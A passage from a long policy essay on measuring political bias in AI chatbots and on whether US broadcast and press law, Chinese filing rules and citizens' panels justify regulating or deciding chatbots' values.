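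Mirrored tests also assume that the two subjects deserve similar treatment. Obama and Reagan had different records, so a fair critic might be harsher about one of them. If most studies contradict one side's claims about a tax, an honest essay for that side will contain less evidence. A test that penalised this difference would reward the model for inventing a balance the research does not support.

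### Asking people from both parties

A regulator could ask citizens instead of a machine to judge whether a model's answers are slanted. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, whose questions Schaul borrowed, showed AI answers to a representative sample of 10,000 Americans and asked whether the answers seemed slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers seem more neutral. According to Schaul, people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position.

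This method has democratic appeal, and a company that wants both parties to trust its product should care about the result. But it measures only how slanted an answer seems, so a model can improve its rating by being vague about a well-established fact that one party's supporters reject.

Partisans may also disagree about which questions are fair. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, called its own test prompts "entirely neutral". One asked for a one-word answer on whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown. The wording favours neither party, but it forces the model to blame one of them.

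### Preference and integrity

David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, want to separate a model's preferences from its honesty about evidence. Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems* sets out their proposal. Viewpoint preference (VP) is a model's tendency to describe some people, institutions or views more favourably than others, whether or not the facts justify it. Epistemic integrity (EI) is its ability to weigh evidence impartially, recall facts, represent other people's views accurately and make well-calibrated forecasts. They combine the two in a formula for ideological bias:

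IB = VP × (1 − EI)

A model with a preference of 0.6 has a bias of 0.06 if its integrity is 0.9, and 0.30 if its integrity is 0.5. Because higher integrity lowers the bias, a model that favours one side only because the evidence does should not count as biased.

The distinction is useful, but the formula works badly for questions that evidence can't settle. A model with perfect integrity would score zero for ideological bias even if it urged every user to support a wealth tax because it thought great fortunes were unfair. A model with no preference would also score zero, even if it handled evidence so badly that it treated a flat Earth as a credible theory. A regulator would do better to look at integrity and preference separately, which the proposal also allows.

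Their best idea is the turnabout test, which keeps a study's method the same and changes only which political side the result favors. A tester might show a model two versions of an invented study, one finding that a tax helped the economy and the other finding that the tax harmed it. The model should rate the method equally well both times, and the tester can check this without knowing whether the tax works.

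In 2026 Rozado reported tests of 30 models. When judging largely nonpolitical work such as proofs, computer code and CVs, the models slightly favoured left-leaning people, though more capable models did so less. When the evidence was political, the leftward bias was larger, and it was no smaller in more capable models. Instructions to be rigorous or to ignore political cues only partly reduced the bias. His summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and a comparison with human judges was still planned.

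Other researchers compare models' answers with those of experts. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions. The models mostly agreed with the consensus but did worse on questions that divided the economists. These are often the questions people argue about in politics, and they have no agreed answer to mark a model against. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) found that models that reasoned about users' long-term welfare came closer to expert opinion where experts agreed, but tended to drift towards their own default views where experts disagreed.

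Models may mishandle evidence and uncertainty more often than they fail to be neutral. *Polistemics* (2026), which tested models on political information in two countries, found that most of the gaps were in how faithfully they reported the evidence they were given and how well they expressed uncertainty. They often answered confidently even when the evidence was vague or contradictory. A model that did this equally for every party could still get an excellent score for neutrality.

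### What could a regulator certify?

A certificate of neutrality would have to fix the exact wording and conditions of the test, since the Washington Post's instructions alone more than doubled GPT-5.5's share of one-sided answers. It would also have to name the product, because API test results may not apply to an app with its own instructions and memory. It would soon be out of date. In Phan and colleagues' test, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average score of any leading model, while the newer Grok 4.3 had the lowest.

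The choice of grader matters most near the pass mark. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed on 8% of the pairs they both graded for even-handedness, while only three percentage points separated the top four models. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted vague replies that avoided the request, whereas Claude marked them down. The two graders applied different standards of neutrality under the same instructions. Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise, so using people instead would not make the results more consistent. Agreement between the model graders doesn't prove them right either, since models trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes.

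Someone also has to choose the issues to test. Anthropic's test mainly covers American politics and gives every topic equal weight, so a minor dispute counts as much as immigration. The political centre differs between countries. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 Swedish issues. Most models were near the centre of Swedish politics, which on some issues would be well to the left in the United States. Grok deviated significantly from it on migration, crime and gender. Officials who chose the issues would face much the same problem as the FCC's staff under the fairness doctrine.

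Developers can also train for a test they know. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on roughly 1,000 prompts. They multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness, so that the model could not earn a high reward by evading the question. Its consistency score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%, both higher than those of any leading model they tested.

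The improvement probably went beyond training to the test, because a different AI model graded the final test and some measures not used in training also improved. But the training and the test relied on the same list of rhetorical techniques. The training also rewarded answers most when they fell midway between a left-wing and a right-wing example, both written by Gemini. If those examples were badly chosen, the model would have learned the wrong midpoint.

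Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can check its results, but any developer can also train a model on the published material. A regulator could instead publish only the method and some sample questions, keep the remaining questions secret, and replace them regularly. Vendors would know more about what to expect than under the GSA's proposal for undisclosed benchmarks. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* argues that the evaluators should be independent of both AI companies and the government. Forum AI sells such evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Independence from the government would still matter, because a government that could secretly choose both the questions and the grader could fail almost any model it disliked.

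With those precautions, a regulator could reasonably certify narrow claims, such as that a particular version of a chatbot gave similar help on 95% of a stated set of mirrored requests, or that it rated the same evidence alike whichever party the evidence favoured. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list different kinds of bias separately instead of combining them into a single grade. A federal agency buying a model to summarise research could then give most weight to how it handles evidence, while one buying a chatbot for the public might care more about equal treatment.

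## Do the reasons for regulating broadcasters apply to AI?

American courts let the government regulate broadcasters' content because frequencies were scarce, and that reason does not apply to AI models. The other justifications proposed in place of scarcity are also weak, at least as grounds for dictating which opinions a model should favour. The practical lessons of broadcast regulation apply to AI better than the legal ones, because officials can put pressure on any company that needs something from them.

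### Ten frequencies for a hundred applicants

In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court based its reasoning on the scarcity of frequencies. If 100 people want to broadcast and there are only 10 frequencies, the government has to turn 90 of them away, or nobody will be heard. The 10 who get licences have no better claim to speak than the 90 who don't, so the government may make them share their frequencies. The Court pointed out that the government could have gone much further than making a station give airtime to a man it had attacked. It could have divided each frequency among several speakers who took turns.

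The broadcasters replied that new technology had ended the shortage of frequencies. The Court doubted this, and added that even if frequencies became available, existing stations would keep an advantage because they already had loyal audiences and links to the networks. These were "the fruit of a preferred position conferred by the Government", and the stations owed their duties partly in return for that position.

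In Red Lion, the justices did not rule on cases in which the government censored a programme, stopped a station from publishing its own views or let the official view dominate, and said these would raise more serious questions. Even if the decision applied fully to chatbots, it would support requiring a model to present opposing views, but not forbidding opinions, which is much of what China's rules do.

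The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for newspapers in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). When Pat Tornillo ran for the Florida legislature in 1972, the *Miami Herald* printed two editorials against him and refused to print his replies. A 1913 Florida law entitled candidates to a free reply in the same type and an equally conspicuous place, and made it a crime to refuse.

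Tornillo's side argued that newspapers had become monopolies, with effective competition surviving in only 4% of large cities and new papers almost impossible to start. Chief Justice Warren Burger set out these arguments at length and said they might have some validity. The Court still struck down the law unanimously, because only government coercion could enforce it. It would have done so even if printing the replies cost nothing, since deciding what goes into a newspaper is the editor's job. The opinion never mentions Red Lion, although a Miami television station that broadcast the same editorials would have had to offer Tornillo a reply.

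In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court added another justification for regulating broadcasters, reasoning that broadcasts reach people in their own homes and that even children too young to read can hear them. The case began one afternoon in 1973, when a New York radio station owned by the Pacifica Foundation played a George Carlin comedy routine that repeated a list of swear words. A man who had heard it while driving with his young son complained. The FCC imposed no penalty but put its ruling in the station's licence file. The Court upheld the FCC but stressed that its decision was narrow and depended on factors such as the time of day.

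Benjamin notes that the Court has since confined both decisions to broadcasting. The Regulatory Review calls on the Court to overrule Red Lion, which would leave no precedent to extend to AI.

### Editing other people's posts

The closest recent precedent concerns social media. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that Texas probably could not apply its law to Facebook's main feed, because a platform that selects and arranges posts acts much like an editor. Texas officials had thought such feeds were skewed against conservatives. The majority replied, in a passage reprinted by the news site Techdirt, that it is not the government's job to "un-bias"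 private speech.

That is a problem for anyone who wants to impose neutrality on chatbots sold to the public, but it's unclear how widely Moody applies. The Court analysed only Facebook's feed and YouTube's homepage, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) points out. The Court also suggested, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, that a company makes fewer editorial choices when it transmits direct messages. A chatbot's answer is private, like a direct message, but the company's own product composes it, so the feed seems the better comparison.

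Only five justices joined the whole opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*. One of them, Amy Coney Barrett, asked in a separate opinion whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, from the privacy group EPIC, treats her as a possible swing vote. EPIC had asked the Court for a narrow ruling, but Barrett's question does suggest that the five might not vote together in a case about a language model.

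### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

A model has no rights, so any right to free speech has to belong to the developer or the user. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) relies on both. Barthold argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set guardrails, and that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. At a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), he deliberately put listeners first and developers last. He observed that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to read him. By then Barthold worked for NetChoice, the trade group that brought the Moody case.

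The listeners' claim has good precedents. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation cite a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. One of the items held was the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine, so Americans may well have a right to read DeepSeek's answers too, whatever rights its Chinese maker has.

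The Court also put listeners first in Red Lion, but there that principle allowed the government to make stations carry more views, while in the postal case it barred the government from interfering. A court deciding which version to apply to chatbots would probably ask whether users can find other views elsewhere, which they can currently do by opening another chatbot.

The developer's claim is less certain, because nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does. Megan Iorio of EPIC told the panel that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it is not. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that steering a model is editing, and gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot promoted for its Catholic outlook. It would be strange if the state could order Truthly to be neutral about religion when it could not give that order to a Catholic newspaper. But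 a developer whose model unexpectedly praises Hitler can hardly call that answer its considered opinion. The claim is therefore stronger for tendencies that a developer trains deliberately than for individual answers. Value mandates target those tendencies, so they are harder to defend than rules about particular harmful outputs.

Courts have barely begun to decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. The judge was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, according to the free-speech group FIRE, which objected to the ruling. But the company could still rely on its users' right to receive the output, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The parties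 announced a settlement in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts the decision with one by a Georgia state court, which suggested that such output could be expressive.

Later cases have not settled the matter either. In 2026, xAI failed to get an order blocking Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge thought the balance of interests heavily favoured the state. The judge also faulted xAI for waiting almost three months to sue, which Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticised. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) describes a social media ruling that protected platforms when they block posts but not when they recommend them. If courts applied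 that distinction to chatbots, a refusal might get more protection than an answer.

Most of these disputes concern injuries to particular people. A judge who lets a grieving parent sue a chatbot company might still stop an official from changing the political views the chatbot expresses. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the panel that the First Amendment has always had limits, so treating chatbot output as speech would not make companies immune from every lawsuit.

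### The government as a customer

The First Amendment limits how the government can treat other people's speech but leaves it fairly free to choose its own. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits is itself speaking to the public, so it may pick a model that suits its message, just as it may decide what to print in a leaflet. The three groups therefore think the order on "woke AI" may well be lawful for models the government buys.

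That freedom is limited roughly to what the contract covers. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad must declare their opposition to prostitution, because the rule controlled what they said outside the work the government was paying for. In 1996 it held that the First Amendment protected a Kansas rubbish haulier who claimed that his county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials. By the same reasoning, an agency may require a neutral model for its own staff, but may not punish the vendor for the vendor's public opinions or require the vendor's public chatbot to be neutral too.

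A model is harder to divide than a charity's budget, though. If a vendor retrained its model to satisfy an agency and then offered that version to everyone, a court would have to decide whether the government had regulated the public version or had only been an important customer.

### What could replace scarcity?

Philip Napoli, who wants to regulate social media in the public interest, identifies other grounds that courts have accepted for regulating a medium. Samples and Matzko, who disagree with him, list these grounds as the medium's use of a public resource, its pervasiveness and its links to technologies that the government already regulates. People could make similar arguments about AI, or argue that the leading models are scarce in practice because so few companies can build them.

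The argument about the number of companies fails almost completely under Tornillo, because the Court was not swayed by the fact that most cities had only one newspaper. The three groups conclude that concentration is a reason to enforce competition law. Cable television is a better precedent for regulators. In 1997, as Just Security notes, the Supreme Court let Congress require cable systems to carry local stations because preserving those stations was so important. But that rule applied regardless of the views the stations broadcast, whereas a value mandate depends on what the model says.

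The answer would change if the government began to license AI developers, perhaps for safety, and allowed only a few. Those few would owe their position to the state, as broadcasters did, and the reasoning in Red Lion would apply to them much better. A licensing scheme adopted for other reasons could therefore help to justify control over content.

Computing power is expensive, but printing presses were too. Coase's reply about steel also applies to chips, because companies that want chips can pay for them. Two developers can train models at the same time without interfering with each other. Someone who cannot afford to build a leading model can adapt a downloadable one for far less, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek.

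The argument from public resources is that developers train their models on text the public wrote, and benefit from state-funded research and the electricity grid. But a developer that copies a web page leaves it available to others, while a station that uses a frequency keeps everyone else off it. Publishers have also generally kept their freedom after accepting public favours. In Tornillo, the Court protected newspapers even though, as a footnote records, they had persuaded Congress to exempt some of their joint operations from antitrust law.

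The most serious of these arguments is that AI can influence its users. A chatbot can adapt its answer to the person asking, who has no easy way to see what it tells other people. Still, Tornillo's supporters also complained that the press could manipulate opinion, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Pacifica supports the argument only a little, because a radio programme can surprise someone who has just switched it on, whereas a chatbot's user has asked a question. In 1997 the Court refused to treat the internet like radio, partly because people seldom come across indecent material there by accident. In 2011 it gave video games full First Amendment protection, even though the player's choices affect what appears on the screen.

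The concern for children in Pacifica is more relevant, since a child who cannot read can talk to a chatbot that accepts speech. That may justify keeping sexual material away from children, but it doesn't justify letting an official decide what adults should hear about taxes. Influence is also an argument against government control as well as for it, because the more people trust a medium, the more harm a government could do by controlling it. Hidden influence is a better argument for requiring disclosure. The three groups think courts might allow such a requirement if it covered only facts.

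### Renewals and filings

These arguments all concern American constitutional law, which does not bind China or the European Union. But any government that tries to control content faces some of the practical problems the FCC faced, though AI changes them.

Licence renewal gave officials influence because stations had to keep coming back for approval. This applies even more strongly to AI developers in China. An American station now renews its licence every eight years, but a Chinese developer has to file for each new service and may want to launch several in that time. Its position is more like that of the networks under Roosevelt, whose stations had to renew every six months. It also has to file before releasing a service, whereas people in Los Angeles had at least heard Shuler's sermons before he lost his station.

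The lesson is weaker in the United States, because a company needs no licence to offer a chatbot and can do without federal contracts if it has enough other customers. Merger review also gives officials less influence over AI developers, who would normally face only competition law. The FCC judges broadcasters' mergers by a public interest standard that, as Benjamin explains, goes well beyond competition. But the FTC, which proposed the policy on accuracy, also reviews mergers, and this narrows the difference.

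### Complaints and test questions

The fairness doctrine depended on complaints, and the Democrats abused it in 1964 by organising them. China's filing test needs no complainant, so it can't be abused that way. The lesson about organised campaigners therefore doesn't apply to it, but the lesson about officials judging content applies more strongly. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the FCC's refusal to give campaigners a right to advertising time, partly because the agency would have had to decide case by case who should be heard. Writing a bank of test questions means deciding thousands of such cases in advance. The people who write the questions gain the power that complainants used to have, and in China these include the companies themselves.

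Where a government relies on complaints, the system is easier to abuse with AI than it was with radio. The Democrats' volunteers had to wait for a radio host to attack somebody, but a campaigner can question a chatbot hundreds of times until it says something objectionable, then publish only that answer. India's brief permit rule followed a single chatbot reply about Modi. American agencies must now ask AI vendors for a way to report biased answers.

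### Different answers for different people

The FCC's staff could play a tape of a disputed programme and know what the audience had heard. A chatbot gives different people different answers, so no single recording shows what all its users were told. But officials can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, which they could not do with a radio host. The lesson that officials struggle to prove a slant therefore applies less strongly to chatbots, at least when the slant appears under test conditions.

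The fairness doctrine's method of measuring balance across a station's programmes does not work for chatbots. A station could answer Monday's programme on Thursday because many of the same people would be listening. If a chatbot argues for a wealth tax in half its answers and against it in the other half, it is balanced overall, but a user who asks only once sees one side. To make sure every user saw both, a regulator would have to require balance within each answer, which is more than the FCC required of any single programme. More answers would then risk breaking the rule, so the chilling effect on developers would be stronger than it was on broadcasters.

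### Signals and downloads

Mexico eventually closed the transmitter that John Brinkley had used to reach American listeners, but neither a developer nor its government can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The lesson that people can escape a national rule therefore applies even more strongly to downloadable models than to broadcasting.

This argument is strongest for determined people, however. Brinkley's audience only had to turn a dial, while running a good model at home takes suitable equipment and some skill. Most people will probably use whichever app is easiest, and a government can block apps or have stores remove them.

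Broadcast regulation offers no guidance on the opposite problem, in which one country's restrictions spread abroad in downloaded models, because the US fairness doctrine never changed what a station in Brazil could broadcast.

### When silence is safe

The justices in Red Lion thought that if broadcasters became timid, the FCC could insist that they cover public issues. The FCC almost never did, so broadcasters could still safely avoid those issues.

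China's regulator has done roughly what the Court expected of the FCC by failing models that refuse too many permitted questions. So the lesson that content rules produce silence doesn't hold for China, at least during the test. Limiting refusals leads to more speech, though much of it may be the government's, since the answers must still avoid forbidden content.

The lesson applies more strongly in the United States. The procurement principles set no limit on refusals, and a chatbot can refuse a question more easily than a station could cancel a programme, because the station had to find something else to fill the time. A vendor may still limit refusals because the agency could object, or because other customers could leave for a rival whose model answers political questions.

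## Who should decide a model's values?

Nobody has a strong enough claim to decide everything a model says. An elected legislature can reasonably forbid particular harms, users can decide how a model talks to them, and developers can choose the defaults of a product that people are free to stop using. Each party's claim is weakest when the model is answering questions about that party.

### Why right answers are not enough

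*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that even if a developer discovered the true theory of morality and built it into a model, other people could still object. Reasonable people disagree about how to live, and evidence and argument alone will not make them agree, so the developer would be imposing its beliefs on everyone who rejected them. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles when people disagree.

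*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) separates the question of whether a system pursues the right aims (alignment) from the question of who may set them (legitimacy). Social media companies gave far more people a way to publish, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should make the rules for speech.

Good results support someone's claim to decide a model's values, but they do not settle it. It also matters whether the people affected authorised the decision, whether the procedure was fair, and whether the decision-maker gave reasons that those people can assess. They also need some way to challenge the decision and replace whoever made it.

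People's belief that a power is legitimate is weaker evidence of its legitimacy than it seems. Abiri cites research in which Chinese respondents saw policies as more legitimate when the policies had proper legal form, even without independent courts and even when the policy was online censorship. Fair and respectful treatment had a larger effect, but a government can evidently gain some acceptance just by following legal formalities.

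The harder a decision is for people to avoid, the more authorisation it needs. Few people mind that newspaper editors are unelected, because they can buy another paper. A rule that binds every chatbot in a country needs more authorisation, because people there can't avoid it by switching to another chatbot.

### Elected governments

Only elected governments are chosen by the public and can be removed by it. Abiri argues that people accept law largely because they see it as their own, and wants public bodies rather than companies to write the rules for influential models. Abiri's earlier *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) sketches a system in which citizens would help write a constitution for AI, special courts would interpret it through published cases, and regulators would enforce it on the leading models.

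An election works only if voters can hear what is wrong with the government. A ruling party that decides what chatbots say about its record influences the voters who are supposed to judge it. Gabriel borrows a test from the philosopher John Rawls, which asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to support the opposition would hardly let the government decide what chatbots say about it.

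Courts and independent regulators sometimes keep ministers in check, as defenders of state-mandated values can argue. But ABC waited seven months for a judge to stop the FCC's early review of its licences, and American presidents of both parties had already exploited milder powers over broadcasters.

A state's claim to decide a model's values is much stronger when a legislature forbids a definable harm to somebody outside the conversation. The European ban on fake intimate images protects people who never agreed to appear in them, and it gives no party an electoral advantage. The American neutrality principles have a weaker basis because they came from a president's order rather than an Act of Congress, and the order's list of objectionable ideas is one party's. They need less authorisation as long as they apply only to models the government buys for its own use.

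### A party that nobody can vote out

The Chinese Communist Party claims to speak for the people without facing competitive elections. Its defenders can make a case for its rules without dismissing elections. Gabriel, again following Rawls, accepts that a non-liberal society may have principles of justice its own members endorse. If most Chinese people want chatbots to protect national unity, it is not obvious why they should have to accept an American company's defaults. The CAC also published a draft of its rules and revised it after public comments, which is more than some democratic governments did before pressuring a developer.

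But support for a rule means little if people could not have learned the case against it, so censoring that case also weakens the evidence that the public agrees. Gabriel argues that governing a territory does not by itself give anyone the right to determine how AI is used there. Some practices are oppressive even when most people support them.

The Party could correctly answer that no public forms its opinions in ideal conditions, and that Western voters also depend on a few large media companies. But a reader who distrusts one of those companies can turn to another, and China blocks many of the alternatives.

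The mandate does not represent Chinese people especially well either. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models answer everyday moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people, so the rules have protected the Party's account of itself without giving the models the outlook of the public it claims to speak for. The rules also have no authority over people abroad who use downloaded Chinese models.

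### The developer's rulebook

OpenAI argues that somebody has to write the rules, because a model cannot work out from intelligence alone how to trade one value against another. Any employee may propose a change to the company's model specification, staff from several departments approve the final text, and dozens of people have written parts of it. OpenAI does not want its models to decide which instructions are good for society, because the company would then be judging morality on a very broad scale.

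OpenAI's approach compares well with most value mandates in giving public reasons. The company publishes its rules, explains many of them and has released tests that measure how well its models comply. But the approach does badly on authorisation. Abiri notes that a company can improve how it applies its rules by copying the procedures of a court, as Meta did with its Oversight Board. Those procedures do not justify the company making rules for public speech in the first place.

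A developer is not a neutral trustee either. One of the *Model Spec*'s three goals is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. That is a normal aim for a business, but it gives OpenAI a reason to please any government that could hurt it.

Developers can fairly answer that customers authorise them by using the product and can withdraw that consent by leaving. This argument works for an adult choosing between chatbots at home, but less well for a pupil whose school has chosen one. OpenAI, for example, has been piloting a version of ChatGPT adapted to Estonia's curriculum.

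### Leaving it to the user

Adults don't need anyone's permission to argue with a Marxist economist or to read only conservative opinions, and customisation extends that freedom to chatbots. OpenAI lets users override many of its defaults, though they must explicitly ask for answers that depart from the model's usual objectivity.

Researchers call the wider aim pluralistic alignment, which *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) defines as the ability to represent and navigate several value systems that may conflict. It can take different forms in different applications. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends that an app advising voters show a range of reasonable views, while a game character can keep to one outlook.

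Gabriel gives three reasons not to rely on what people appear to want. People sometimes want things that harm them. They also have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others live. And those who have had few opportunities may learn to want very little, so a model that followed their wishes would preserve that unfairness. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds a problem specific to chatbots. Post-training that rewards answers people like trains models to agree with them, so a model may express many views across the population while each user hears mostly their own.

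None of this gives officials the right to correct what an adult chooses to read. People have always chosen newspapers that match their views, and a chatbot's user can at least ask for the other side. But a user's authority doesn't extend to other people, which makes it easy to defend OpenAI's rule against helping someone exploit a neighbour's insecurities to change how the neighbour votes.

Customisation also leaves somebody to choose the defaults, which OpenAI itself calls powerful.

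### A constitution written by a thousand Americans

Citizens' panels could choose those defaults. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) favours principles that come from fair public deliberation and that people actively endorse. Anthropic tried something like this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Anthropic used Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers to fit a written list of principles (the constitution) and is then rewarded in further training for answers that fit it.

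*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after voting on 30. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, which left 275 statements.

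The rule for choosing among these statements was stricter than a majority vote. Software sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed, and the cut-off came to 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss. Even a statement with unanimous support in one group needed about 72% support in the other.

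The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age and religion, and did equally well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics it tended to reframe the question positively, while the other model was more likely to refuse. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

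*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) finds this more democratic than the usual methods but warns that it is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication partly addresses that concern, since either group could block a statement. But a minority spread across both groups could not, and the recruiters had no data for balancing the sample by race. The rule also favours statements on which the two groups already agree. It can therefore produce a sensible general character for a chatbot, but it tends to leave out the political disputes that make people ask who should decide.

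### OpenAI consults nineteen countries

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the model specification, each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. A model instructed to apply the specification then ranked the same answers.

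People agreed with that model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is rough because OpenAI chose the requests, participants had to read English, and the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences affected its rankings.

OpenAI's staff decided what to do with the results. They clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the party or subject. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that participants also gave substantial support to political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass targeting. The company postponed a decision on erotica for adults. The study led OpenAI to change the document it trains its models to follow,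 whereas Anthropic's experiment had trained a separate model and compared its answers.

The refusal on tailored political content is defensible, because participants judged one answer at a time and nobody asked them to imagine millions of personalised election messages. But OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views, and it lists "legitimacy concerns" among the study's limitations.

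A follow-up study showed how much a summary of public opinion leaves out. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned participants' comments into criteria for good answers to 986 requests, such as giving the case for and against a universal basic income. The researchers then asked 982 people, most of them from the first study, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons. A model trained on such criteria would therefore fit the group's combined preferences better than those of most individual participants. The researchers also warn that their shortened version of the criteria often reflects the group's dominant views.

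### Who has the last word?

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) uses the "ladder" of citizen participation to distinguish consulting people from giving them power. OpenAI's exercise was consultation. Anthropic's went further because the votes largely determined the principles, but the company designed the process and was free to ignore the result.

Beltoft and colleagues propose a continuing process for deciding the values of a publicly backed Danish model. The model's constitution would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. If people still disagreed about values after informed discussion, and the disagreement followed social lines, the constitution would print the minority's version beside the majority's with equal standing. The same body would draft both so that nobody could weaken the minority's case by writing it badly. Readers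 could then see whether one group kept losing, which might be a sign of capture.

They also simulated attempts to sabotage the process. The constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that 75% of the deliberating committee acted in good faith. This result is reassuring about organised campaigns like the Democrats' fairness complaints. But it doesn't cover the harder problem of a government that picks the committee, because it depends on most members acting in good faith.

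Somebody must design any such process before the public has approved it, as the Danish researchers acknowledge. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about choosing the participants, questions and voting rule, and warns that a process that looks democratic could produce an unrepresentative result. Voting theory can't remove the need for these choices, since, as Gabriel recalls, every method of combining people's rankings has been proved to break at least one mild condition of reasonableness. A panel is still a good way to learn what the public would accept after some thought, but it only advises whoever is in charge unless a legislature gives it binding authority.

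### Human rights as a limit

International human rights law has unusually wide support. Gabriel points out that people endorse human rights for different reasons, religious or practical, and that African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions all offer justifications for them. Nearly every government has formally committed to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression and access to information. This commitment makes it harder for a government to defend its censorship as a local custom.

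Human rights law gives much less help with what a model should say. Rights against violence or interference are widely accepted but rule out only some behaviour, while rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support. Neither kind determines how a chatbot should summarise the case for a wealth tax. Human rights law also mainly concerns what states owe individuals, so someone would have to work out what it requires of a developer.

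It therefore works better as a limit on every other claimant than as a complete set of values. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes that pluralistic alignment begin with a non-negotiable minimum, and acknowledges that this would exclude many preferences people actually have. The minimum would overrule a majority that wanted chatbots to insult a minority, as rights are largely meant to do.

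### Many models instead of one

When models compete, no single authority has to decide their values. Ball and Hackemann compare models to newspapers, in that no single one will ever be neutral, but a reader with several can get closer to a fair picture. People can also stop using a model they dislike without winning an election or a lawsuit.

For this to work, the models have to differ and people have to notice. A few companies make most of the leading models, and the 20 models that Haslett and colleagues tested all leaned towards American moral views. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) explains that even a model that offers several perspectives may take the same categories for granted in all of them. For example, it may discuss a planning question from many sides but always assume that you can judge a street's accessibility by looking.

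Large markets can also make models more alike. Ball and Hackemann suggest that a developer may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone to avoid the cost of separate versions. Downloadable models make variety easier, because a small group can adapt one cheaply. Competition doesn't give anyone a right to govern, but it makes a developer's lack of authorisation much easier to tolerate. A mandate that forces every model to give the same answers removes that benefit.

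### The censor's toolkit

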